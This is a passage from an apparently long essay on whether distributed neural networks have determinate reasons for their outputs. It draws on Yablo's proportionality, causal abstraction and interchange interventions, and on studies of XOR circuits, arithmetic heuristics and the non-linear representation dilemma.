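Finally, they removed the whole main circuit and searched the rest of the model for another one. The best one they found reproduced less than 0.05 per cent of the effect. They also found no strong backup when they removed only the top 20 connections and searched again.

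So language models are not redundant everywhere. The hotel's recommendation did not change when any one feature was removed, and GPT-2 small could name Mary without its three name movers, but here a small set of connections was necessary. Many weaker connections also contributed, since GPT-2 small needed 1,342 connections, not just those 20, to reproduce 85 per cent of the effect.

The result is also compatible with considerable redundancy later in the model. One of the most important connections carries the input into the first block of neurons. Changing what passes through it can corrupt the information reaching every later part that relies on it, including any backups. Wang and colleagues instead removed heads near the end of the process, when the information those heads used was still available to other heads. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed a backup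 spread over very many connections.

The experiment's paired sentences differ only in the verb, so if a model favours people after "inspected" and things after "flooded", the verb made the difference. This is a simple explanation in terms of the input, contrastive in Lipton's sense, and it holds however many connections carried the information.

### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

The closest match to the hotel network is in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examines how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models were two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers replaced the activity of individual parts of each model with their activity on a different arithmetic prompt, and found that much of the computation happens in blocks of neurons in the middle and late layers. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons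 in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule of thumb. One neuron, for example, is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of just one operand, such as whether it is even.

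Rough rules can together produce the exact answer to a subtraction even if none of them performs it. In an invented example, one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers from 140 to 160, and a third favours numbers that end in 8. Each rule favours many numbers, but 158 is the only number that all three favour.

To check that the real rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. It usually fell less on other problems. Most answers therefore stayed correct without a whole type of rule, partly because the remaining rules still supported them. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons in each layer brought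 accuracy close to zero.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more of the rule-following neurons should have applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. As in the hotel network, the outcome depended on the total weight in favour of an answer, not the number of considerations behind it.

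There may be no single rule that made the model answer 158, but not because any fact is missing. Researchers can measure how active each neuron was on this problem and how much it raised the score of 158. They can also distinguish a rule that contributed to the answer from one that only applied to the problem. For example, a neuron that responds to most problems starting with an even number might stay inactive for "226 − 68 =". Its rule would then fit the problem but play no part in the answer, just as Maria might want to save her client money but choose a hotel for the commission.

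The list of rules is less certain than the measurements of the neurons. The researchers chose the types of rule after looking at patterns of activity, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. They acknowledge that people may impose their own concepts on a model this way. Another researcher might agree about what every neuron did but divide the neurons into different rules, and so give different reasons for the answer 158.

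## Reasons at a higher level of description

When many parts of a network, such as input features, attention heads or neurons, contribute to an output and none is decisive, no single part is the reason for it. But their many small influences may together make up one state at a coarser level of description, and the output may depend on that state, however the parts produced it. If so, a distributed computation can have a determinate reason.

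### Red or scarlet

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the best-known example of this idea in 1992, and The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells it. A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo says that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet. "Scarlet" is too specific, since she would also have pecked at a crimson target, and "coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored a green one. A cause that is neither too specific nor too general is *proportional* to its effect.

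Yablo turns this into a test in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. One candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred with the first but without the second. Redness screens off scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and isn't screened off by any less specific version.

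In the hotel network, "it had enough in its favour" passes this test if it means that the weights of the hotel's features add up to at least 5. A more specific candidate, that the hotel had all five features, fails because the network would still have recommended a hotel that had enough without all five. A less specific candidate, that the weights add up to at least 4, fails because the network would have rejected a hotel with a total of exactly 4. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* has a similar example, in which a 32-pound picture falls because its hook can hold only 20 pounds. The proportional cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds.

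Five features allow 32 possible hotels. The network recommends the 13 that have enough in their favour and rejects the other 19. If our hotel had not had enough in its favour, the network would have rejected it, whatever combination of features it had instead. Having enough in its favour is therefore a but-for cause of the recommendation, although no single feature is.

Yablo developed the idea of proportional causes to defend the claim that mental states cause actions. He argues that pain can cause someone to wince even if a state of their brain already guarantees the wince, because the pain doesn't compete with the brain state, just as redness doesn't compete with scarlet. If the person would still have winced had a different pattern of neurons produced the same pain, the pain is the more proportional cause. By the same reasoning, a higher-level state may be the reason for a network's output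 even if the network's weights and activations completely determine that output.

Philosophers disagree about whether a causal claim must be proportional to be true. Yablo thinks it is false that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet. Woodward, in chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), treats proportionality as a matter of degree and doesn't require it for truth. On his view, "it had enough in its favour" could be the best causal explanation of the recommendation without being the only true one.

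*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that Yablo's stricter view has trouble with backup causes. If Suzy had touched her rock but not thrown it, Billy's throw would still have broken the glass. So touching the rock screens off throwing it, and by Yablo's test her throw was not a cause. This counts against using proportionality to define causation, but proportionality can still help us choose between descriptions of a cause. The survey also reports Sartorio's suggestion that proportionality rightly favours a disjunctive cause in some cases of overdetermination.

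But not every disjunction is acceptable. Sophie might also peck if someone tickled her chin or sent a current through her brain. "A red target, a tickle or a current" then screens off "a red target", but it is a much worse explanation of why she pecked. Woodward proposes keeping causes separate when they work through distinct pathways. By that rule, "enough in its favour" describes the original hotel network well, because every combination of features acts through one sum. It suits the price-first network less, because some hotels are recommended through the shortcut and others through the backup. Both networks recommend the same 13 hotels, so we have to look inside them to tell whether a coarse description fits.

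### Translating states and interventions

Computer scientists have a precise account of when a coarse description fits. A simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed system if the two behave in matching ways under interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this to say what it takes for a brain or a network to carry out a particular computation. In slightly adapted notation, their basic condition is

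τ(Run(L[i])) = Run(H[ω(i)]).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- L is the detailed or "low-level" model, such as a network with all its units, and H is the simpler "high-level" model.
- i is an intervention on L, such as fixing the activation of one unit, and L[i] is the model after that intervention.
- Run gives the value that every variable takes when the model runs.
- τ (tau) translates a complete state of L into a complete state of H. We call it the *alignment map*.
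- ω (omega) translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H.

To compute the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention first, then apply it to the simple model and run that. The two sides must be equal for every intervention that ω covers.

Both maps can be partial, so some states and interventions of the network may have no translation. But they must be surjective, meaning that every state or intervention of the simple model is the translation of at least one in the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls surjectivity essential to any kind of abstraction, although some earlier definitions did not require it of τ.

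In a *constructive abstraction*, we sort the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model, and may leave some out. A rule for each group converts its activations into a value of the corresponding simple variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that we can build any such translation in three steps: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging some of the values that each group can take. The paper connects the last step with Yablo's pigeon because it turns scarlet and crimson into red.

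For the hotel network, we can put all five features into one group, whose value is "enough" for 13 combinations and "not enough" for 19. If we take away the price, the network's total is 5, the simple model's value is still "enough", and both models recommend the hotel. If we also take away the pool, the total is 4, the value becomes "not enough", and both models reject the hotel.

A network's activations can take any numerical value, so researchers cannot try every possible intervention. They rely instead on interchange interventions, like those in the GPT-2 small experiments described earlier. They run the network on a *source* input, copy the activations of one group of units, and insert them into a run on a *base* input. They then make the corresponding change to the simple model and check whether the outputs match. The copied activations always have a clear translation, because the simple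 model's variable has a known value on the source input. The proportion of swaps for which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and a score of 1 is a perfect fit.

### Two pairs, alike in the same way

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A pair of circles and a pair of squares get a "yes", and so do a circle with a square and a star with a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

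An obvious way to solve the task is to check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and then check whether those two results are the same. The simple model is a circuit that does this, with one variable for each check.

The network has 13 units, and its four inputs are numbers that stand for the objects, each 0 or 1. Four hidden units compare them. U1 is the first number minus the second, and U2 is the second minus the first. U3 and U4 do the same for the third and fourth numbers, and any negative result becomes 0. If the first pair matches, U1 and U2 are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. So U1 + U2, which we can call d₁, is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and d₂ = U3 + U4 does the same for the second pair. With the help of four more hidden units, the output unit computes

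|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × d₁ − 0.99 × d₂,

and again replaces a negative result with 0. An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | Result of the formula | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

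The circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network. U1 and U2 together correspond to "the first pair matches", which is true when U1 and U2 are equal, and U3 and U4 together correspond to "the second pair matches". The translation leaves out the other four hidden units.

We can test this with an interchange intervention on the base input 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network outputs "no". We then copy in the values of U1 and U2, which are 0 and 1, from the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair differs. Both d₁ and d₂ are now 1, and the network outputs "yes". The circuit gives the same answer, because if we change its first check to "differs", both checks have the same result.

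A source input that began 1, 0 would have set U1 to 1 and U2 to 0, and the network would have given the same answer. It treats the two patterns alike, as Sophie does scarlet and crimson. "U2 was active" is therefore too specific an explanation of the answer, and "the first pair differed" is at the right level. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a larger network of this kind, with the same subtractions in its output formula and three shapes as possible objects. Their code checks the network against the circuit on all 81 inputs and on more than half a million swaps.

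### Turning the axes

People designed those two networks to match the circuit. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for the circuit in networks that had learned the task from examples. A list of random numbers represented each object, and the trained networks answered perfectly even for objects that were not in their training examples.

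The researchers first tried to match the circuit's two checks with groups of neurons. In the first hidden layer, the best match from an exhaustive search scored 0.60, and another method reached 0.73, where chance is about 0.5. When they rotated the layer's activation space, the fit rose to between 0.88 and 1.00, depending on the size of the network and how many dimensions they assigned to the checks.

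We can picture the activity of two units as a point on a graph, with one axis for each unit. A rotation leaves the point where it is and measures it along new axes. In the altered hotel network, hidden unit A is price plus pool and B is price minus pool, so neither stands for the price. But (A + B)/2 and (A − B)/2 are exactly the price and the pool. If we copy A alone from one hotel to another, we may get half the value for a good price and half the value for a pool. Copying along the price axis instead changes only the price.

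In the researchers' example, a network has to answer "yes" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs on axes turned by 20 degrees, and it answers "yes" if their activations add up to more than 1.8. On the input 0, 1, the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "no". Suppose we try to change only the first input to 1 by copying the first unit's activation, 0.60, from a run on 1, 1. The sum becomes 1.54, so the answer is still "no", although it should be "yes". If we instead turn the axes back by 20 degrees and copy the value along the first axis, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers "yes".

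Nobody knows the correct rotation for a trained network beforehand. The researchers' method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation gradually until swaps have the effects that the circuit predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a separate set of dimensions for each variable, plus a remainder that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

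The method often failed to find a circuit, despite having so much freedom. The fit was at most 0.67 in the second hidden layer and about 0.5 in the third, perhaps because the network had already combined its two checks by then. The method also could not make a small untrained network behave like the circuit. It began to succeed on untrained networks only when their hidden layer was far larger than the input.

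The researchers also tested whether the dimensions for "the first pair matches" only stored which objects were in the pair. They searched those dimensions for the first object's identity and did no better than chance, so the network seems to have represented the relation itself.

A language model gave the opposite result. The researchers had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". A simple model with a variable for whether the first word implies the second fitted perfectly. But the part of the activation space matched to that variable split almost perfectly into two smaller parts, one for each word's identity. The part that seemed to represent "a taxi is a car" was recording the words "taxi" and "car". A perfect fit can therefore show that the output depends on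 some state without showing that we have described the state correctly.

### Whether this is the hidden code

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded in 1990 that a hidden discrete code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument. The same-or-different networks appear to contain such a code. Their neurons take part in both checks, but an experimenter can change the network's verdict on the first pair without changing its verdict on the second. Each verdict has a meaning and its own effect on the answer. Rotation is also a modest kind of decoding, since it is the same for every input and exactly reversible.

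Like the activation patterns in Network A, these verdicts last only while the network processes an input, so they are not stored beliefs. But a state of this kind could show which of his beliefs Clouseau was using.

The trained networks show that it is unsafe to infer, as the 1990 argument does, that particular items cannot play separate roles just because weights are shared and units are uninterpretable. Someone defending the argument could still fairly say that the same-or-different task has an unusually neat solution and that Network A may contain nothing so orderly, since a discrete code in one network does not imply one in another.

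A more troubling reply is that the researchers found the circuit because they told the search what to look for. The search's failures elsewhere are evidence against this, but only because the researchers limited it to alignment maps that are rotations. If any alignment map were allowed, almost any network could provably count as carrying out almost any algorithm for its task.

Even if the code is real, it gives the network discrete reasons, but more than one. When the network outputs "yes" for two matching pairs, it does so because the first pair matches and because the second does, and each match is a but-for cause. Clouseau's conclusion could still be overdetermined at this level if his brain had a separate state for each belief and he used both. To find a but-for cause, we would then need an even higher-level description, such as "he believed something that contradicted the butler's story".

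### When the simple model fits only some inputs

Perfect fits are rare in larger networks. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then asked what the network had computed by each of its 12 layers. In one simple causal model, it had added the first two numbers and still had to add the third. In others, it had added a different pair first or had not yet added anything.

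Swaps showed that the network still held the three numbers separately up to layer 4. By layer 11 it had the complete sum. Between those layers, no informative model fitted well, though the one that adds the first two numbers first fitted better than the others. The network seemed to move gradually from one stage to the next, and to be further along on some inputs than on others.

If 70 per cent of swaps turn out as a simple model predicts, the model might be roughly right for all inputs, or right for some and wrong for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different inputs to different simple models. They assign inputs that none of these models fits to a "trivial model", which specifies no intermediate steps. They call the proportion of inputs that get an informative model the *strength* of the explanation, and they measure its faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy.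 Requiring greater faithfulness usually reduces strength.

They also tried this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not true and false)". When they required perfect faithfulness, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. So the question of which intermediate result the network relied on may have a good answer for most inputs and no known answer for the others.

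We should be careful about applying this to a single output. A swap always involves two inputs, so the fit describes a set of inputs rather than any one of them. The procedure also assigns each input to only one model, starting with the model that covers the most inputs, so another model might fit the same input too.

A rule that matches a network's output in most cases can still give the wrong reason for one of them. In the hotel network, the rule "recommend a hotel if it has a good price and is central" gives the same result as the network for 27 of the 32 possible hotels, or 84 per cent. Our hotel is one of the 27. But if we change its price from good to poor, the rule rejects it and the network still recommends it.

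Even so, an imperfect model is sometimes the better explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the same-or-different circuit, except that one pair of unlike objects puts it into the state it normally has for matching pairs, so it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated model with this exception would fit perfectly. But the simpler model lets us say that the network answered wrongly because it took the two objects to be alike. People also act on mistaken beliefs, and Clouseau may be wrong about the train. If we always added an exception to make the model fit, we could never say that a network acted on a mistake.

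The drawback is that an imperfect model leaves out details that affected the output. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* describes a tension in Woodward's account. The account implies that we shouldn't discard such details, but Woodward also treats how people actually reason as evidence of how we ought to reason, and people do discard them.

### True but thin

If the traveller asks why the assistant recommended this hotel, "it had enough in its favour" is true and names a but-for cause, but it is nearly useless because, like the hotel's complete reason, it only restates the network's rule. Pîslar and colleagues' trivial model has a similar fault. In the addition task, its only intermediate variable is the sum of all three numbers, so it fits perfectly at every layer without showing how the network computes that sum.

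A total of considerations may also be the wrong kind of thing to be a reason. When Maria weighs up the price, the location and the pool, "it has enough in its favour" is the conclusion she reaches, not a fourth point for her to weigh. If the reason for a choice is the consideration it was based on, a total doesn't qualify. A defender could reply that people do sometimes choose on balance, and that it is then more honest to say "on balance it was good enough" than to pick out the price. That seems right, but the defender then concedes that no particular consideration was the reason.

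Some coarse reasons are more informative than this. Suppose a different network has a hidden unit for comfort, which switches on when a hotel has at least two of good reviews, breakfast and a pool. The network recommends a hotel if the comfort unit is on and the price is good. Our hotel has all three features, so removing any one of them does not change the recommendation. But if we copy the comfort unit's state from a hotel that has only a pool, the network no longer recommends our hotel. Comfort is therefore a but-for cause, although good reviews, breakfast and the pool are not. The network itself merges the three features, because the comfort unit passes on only whether it is on or off, not which of the three the hotel has. "Because it is comfortable and has a good price" is a true and informative answer, and it correctly leaves out the location.

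The answer would be just as good if the comfort network spread that state over many units that jointly played the same role. In this way, a network with distributed representations could have determinate reasons that are also worth reporting. The answer still gives two reasons, but it doesn't have to choose among the three comforts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard make a related distinction: a system may satisfy their definition of carrying out a computation even though that computation explains little of its behaviour. A good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces because she is following the circuit, she should also manage it with arrows that point up or down. By this standard, "comfortable and well priced" is a good explanation, because the traveller can infer from it that a well-priced hotel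 with breakfast and good reviews would also be recommended, wherever it was. The traveller can't predict anything from "enough in its favour" without already knowing the weights and the threshold.

The original hotel network has no comfort unit. We could group its features ourselves and treat any of the seven joint causes as one variable, which would then be a but-for cause. But all seven fail Yablo's test, because the network would still have recommended the hotel if the hotel had lost only some of the features in any one group. "Enough in its favour" passes the test, but that answer gave the traveller almost no information.

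## Whether the higher-level description is unique

We know that the comfort network in the previous section has a unit that stands for comfort because we put it there. With a trained network, researchers have to propose a description and test whether it fits. They seldom check whether a different description would fit just as well. If two descriptions fit equally well but give different reasons for the same output, a good fit does not establish what the reason was.

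### Every account of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues made this check in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search completely. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. They then looked for explanations of how the network computed XOR, using two strategies that researchers also use on large networks.

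One strategy is to find circuits in the network first and then interpret them. The researchers removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and ran what was left as a separate network. If it still computed XOR without error, they counted it as a perfect circuit. Next they looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. For each reading, they set a cut-off for each neuron, treated activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and assigned the neuron a gate that fit these values. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in all.

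The other strategy starts from an algorithm and searches for neurons that could represent its steps, using interchange interventions as the test. Two formulas for XOR both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

When the researchers widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit a formula rose from 8 to 3,700. The count of readings is too low because they skipped circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect fit for a formula.

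Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on between one and six logic gates at once. The number of accounts dropped significantly as gates were added, up to four, and then levelled off. The researchers had expected a drop because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity. Language models perform far more than six tasks, which might leave fewer rival accounts of each. But they are also vastly larger, and a complete count is not feasible.

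The researchers did find many valid circuits in part of a somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers reduced each image to three numbers, and its last layers turned these into an answer. The last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the early layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But those circuits differ only in how they turn the three numbers into an answer, so the count doesn't show how much rival accounts would disagree about which parts of the image mattered.

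### The same reason in different places

Méloux and colleagues call two accounts incompatible if they describe different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Someone who wants to edit a network needs to know about both kinds of difference. But if two accounts differ only in which neurons represent a consideration, they still describe the same consideration.

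Many of the rivals differ even less than that. For a second XOR network of the same size, the researchers tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length, and four fitted. One is "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1". Another is "it is false that either both inputs are 1 or neither is", which uses the same neurons as the first and only swaps which of their states counts as 1. The other two repeat the condition that at least one input is 1. All four therefore amount to "at least one, but not both".

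Either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could stand for "at least one input is 1", so there was a real disagreement about where the network represents it. The location matters for editing the network, but it doesn't change the explanation of why the output was 1.

The formula "A is 1 and B is not, or B is 1 and A is not" gives the same outputs as the other formulas, but for a different reason. Suppose A is 1 and B is 0. On this formula, the network outputs 1 because A is 1 and B is not. On the others, it outputs 1 because at least one input is 1 but not both, and it never computes which one. This formula was not among the four that fitted, so the test ruled out a rival reason in this network but left several locations possible.

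The readings of circuits look more worrying, since the second network had 114,230 of them. The researchers list all 24 readings of one circuit. One neuron means "not both inputs are 1" in half of those readings and "neither input is 1" in the other half. The two cut-offs they report for that neuron explain the difference.

| Number of inputs that are 1 | Neuron's activation | With the cut-off at −0.003 | With the cut-off at 0.321 |
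|---|---|---|---|
| none | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| one | between the two cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| two | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting reading | | "not both" | "neither" |

The neuron's activation has three levels and falls as more inputs are on. Both readings reduce these three levels to two values. If we allowed the neuron three values, we could say that it tracks how many inputs are on, and the conflict between the two readings would disappear.

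Other readings of the same circuit conflict more seriously. In some, the output depends on only one of the two neurons in the second hidden layer, and in others, only on the other. But the researchers checked these readings only against the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Changing one neuron while holding the other fixed would show which one the output depends on.

Each of the 85 perfect circuits would have been enough to compute XOR by itself, just as each of the hotel's five sufficient reasons would have been enough for the recommendation. All 85 claims of sufficiency can be true together. A conflict arises only if someone calls one circuit *the* circuit, as researchers often do. Méloux and colleagues collected examples of this wording from the literature, including "discover the circuit" in the study of GPT-2 small that found the name movers.

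### Any network, any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of a formula to whole neurons. Other researchers use more flexible alignment maps, such as the rotations in the same-or-different experiment. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs if the map can be any reversible function.

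- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs put any layer of the network into the same state.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map in two parts, the first of which covers normal runs. Each state belongs to only one input, so the state determines which input the network received. The map labels the state with the values that the algorithm's variables should have for that input.

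The second part deals with interventions. Suppose an experimenter copies one label from a run on another input. The result may be a combination of labels that no input produces by itself, and the map must translate it back into some state of the network. The possible combinations can be put in a numbered list, but activations vary continuously, so the states that lead to any given output are too numerous for any such list. The map can therefore always send each combination to an unused state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, which in effect makes the map an enormous look-up table of the algorithm's answers.

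The price-first and price-last networks recommend the same hotels, but a good price helped produce the recommendation of our hotel only in the first. If we treat these networks as algorithms, the theorem applies to any third, larger network that recommends the same hotels and meets the five assumptions. One map shows that this network follows the price-first algorithm, and another shows that it follows the price-last one. The two maps therefore imply different reasons for its recommendation of our hotel.

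The following experiment doesn't decide between the two algorithms. We run the network on our hotel, copy in the shortcut's state from a hotel that lacks only the good price, and hold the backup off. The network should now reject our hotel according to the price-first algorithm, but still recommend it according to the price-last algorithm. However, "copy in the shortcut's state" is an instruction about the algorithm, and it corresponds to a different change in the network's activations under each map. The change under the price-first map leads to a rejection and the change under the price-last map doesn't, so both predictions come true.

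Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB ("A and B ... A gave it to") or ABBA. They tested four sizes of Pythia and trained a second neural network to serve as the map. The algorithm fitted perfectly even when the language models were untrained, with random weights.

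The theorem does not cover this result, because an untrained model does not solve the task. The failure also differs from the one in the theorem, where many accounts fit a network that solves the task. Here an account fitted a model that could not have been doing what the account describes. The map had itself learned to do the task, and each swap passed the map's answer to the model.

In the same-or-different task, the choice of map affected an earlier finding. The circuit's two checks seemed to fade in the deeper layers under rotations, but they fitted almost perfectly in every layer under the more flexible maps. The conclusion that the network had combined its checks by the later layers therefore depends on an assumption about how it would have stored them.

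### Rocks, walls and weights

Philosophers had already met a similar problem. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every simple program of a certain kind. A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different physical states. We can pair the first with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on, and then say that the rock is running the program. John Searle similarly claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

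Most philosophers concluded from these arguments that a physical system doesn't run a program merely because its states can be paired with the program's states. The pairing covers only what the rock actually did, while a program also determines what would have happened with a different input. David Chalmers therefore required the parts of the physical system to have the same causal relations to each other as the parts of the program.

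Geiger and colleagues point out in their paper on computational explanation that the new theorem is stronger than the old arguments because it holds even under Chalmers's requirement. The maps also give the right result for interventions, and an experimenter can change one variable of the algorithm without changing the others.

This suggests an argument that the reason for a network's output is indeterminate.

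1. Researchers can read every weight of a network and change any activation, so they are not missing any evidence.
2. Several accounts fit all of this evidence, and some of them give different reasons for the same output.
3. If one of these accounts were the correct one, some fact about the network would make it correct.
4. All the facts about the network are already in, and they favour none of the accounts.
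5. So there is no fact about which reason is correct.

The argument is appealing because it rules out the usual reply that better instruments might find the answer. A receipt could have settled the question about the shopper who bought apples and oranges, but when a network's weights are already known, there is no similar record left to find.

The step from 2 to 4 is the weak one. In step 2, an account "fits" if it passes a particular test, such as interchange interventions with some class of maps. Step 4 requires that nothing else about the network favours one account over another. Passing the test does not establish this. The account based on the order of names passed perfectly on untrained models, yet we can tell from facts the test left out that it is false of these models, whose weights are random. Similarly, the price-last map might fit a network only because the map contains a huge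 table of answers, while the price-first map just reads off one unit. This known difference between the two accounts is not obviously irrelevant.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that no difference of this kind is relevant to which account is correct. Anyone who rejects this premise has to say which differences are relevant.

### Restricting the maps

An obvious proposal is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This blocks the theorem, whose look-up tables are far from linear. The restriction also fits how the network computes, because each layer begins with weighted sums and can therefore use linearly encoded information directly. If we can recover a variable only through a complicated function, the network may not be able to recover it at all.

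The experiments give some support to this proposal. When Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model through its training, the fit with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. With the most flexible maps, the fit was near perfect throughout, even before the model had learned anything. But they admit that they cannot turn this pattern into a formal argument for linear maps. The linear fit was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so some of the fit can come from the map itself, even when the map is linear.

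A network may also store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction in activation space and its position in the sequence as the magnitude along that direction. A search with linear maps could miss this encoding. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no trained large language model that stored one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly.

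The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that researchers who allow only linear maps may overlook how a network really works, but if they allow all maps, every algorithm fits. They could accept more complicated maps only when these fit much better, but there is no agreed standard for how much better the fit must be to justify the added complexity. The same problem arose in an older debate about training small classifiers to read information from a network's activations, and it was never resolved.

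Requiring linearity also rules out none of the accounts that Méloux and colleagues counted, because those accounts assign each step to whole neurons, which is already stricter than allowing rotations.

Méloux and colleagues thought that simplicity was not enough to choose among those explanations. They doubted that we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments, preferring smaller circuits still left more than one explanation. Some explanations are also equally simple. Suppose a hotel network has two identical hidden units that both detect a good price in a central location. An account that uses one unit is exactly as simple as an account that uses the other. These accounts disagree only about where in the network the detection happens, but accounts that give different reasons can also be equally simple. "Price, reviews and breakfast"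 is no simpler than "price, reviews and pool", and the original hotel network gives all three extras the same weight.

A preference for simple maps works better against look-up tables, which have a separate entry for every input. Most people would agree that such a table is not a discovery about the network. The preference can therefore rule out the most extreme rivals without an exact rule for how much simplicity should count, although it will leave some closer cases undecided.

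### Success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer a different solution. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network carries out every algorithm that some map fits, because each map would let an experimenter control the network. But they count an algorithm as a good explanation only if it helps us predict what happens with new inputs or after more training, as the circuit for the pairs task does.

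The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained did badly by this standard. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but fit poorly when tested on a different set of names from the one used in training. A map that correctly identified where a model stores the order of names should have worked for any names. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variations on a task, such as a price given in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

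This test is practical, and it counts strongly against maps that do the computation the network is supposed to do. But it is limited as a way to find the one correct account. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for all possible inputs, so in principle the map in the proof would always pass. Learned maps fail on new names because researchers have to find them from a limited sample. A map that works beyond its sample must follow some regular pattern, so requiring success on new inputs is partly a more testable way of requiring simplicity.

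XOR has only four possible inputs, so we cannot decide between explanations of an XOR network by testing it on new ones. New inputs also cannot help us distinguish the price-first and price-last algorithms, because both give the same answer for all 32 hotels.

Geiger and colleagues also say that how good an explanation is depends on what the person asking wants to predict. For one exactly specified behaviour of one system at one time, they say, it is hard to ask for more than a map that gives full control. The traveller's question is close to that case, since it is about one recommendation. A traveller who wants to know what the assistant will recommend next month has reason to prefer the account that predicts best, but if the traveller asks only whether price played a part this time, the answer depends on which units were on.

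### Sorting the rivals into groups

Researchers can ask which accounts differ in a way that matters, instead of choosing a single account. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two accounts as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. This definition compares the whole families of networks that carry out each account. It allows for the finding that one circuit can have many interpretations and that many circuits can share one interpretation.

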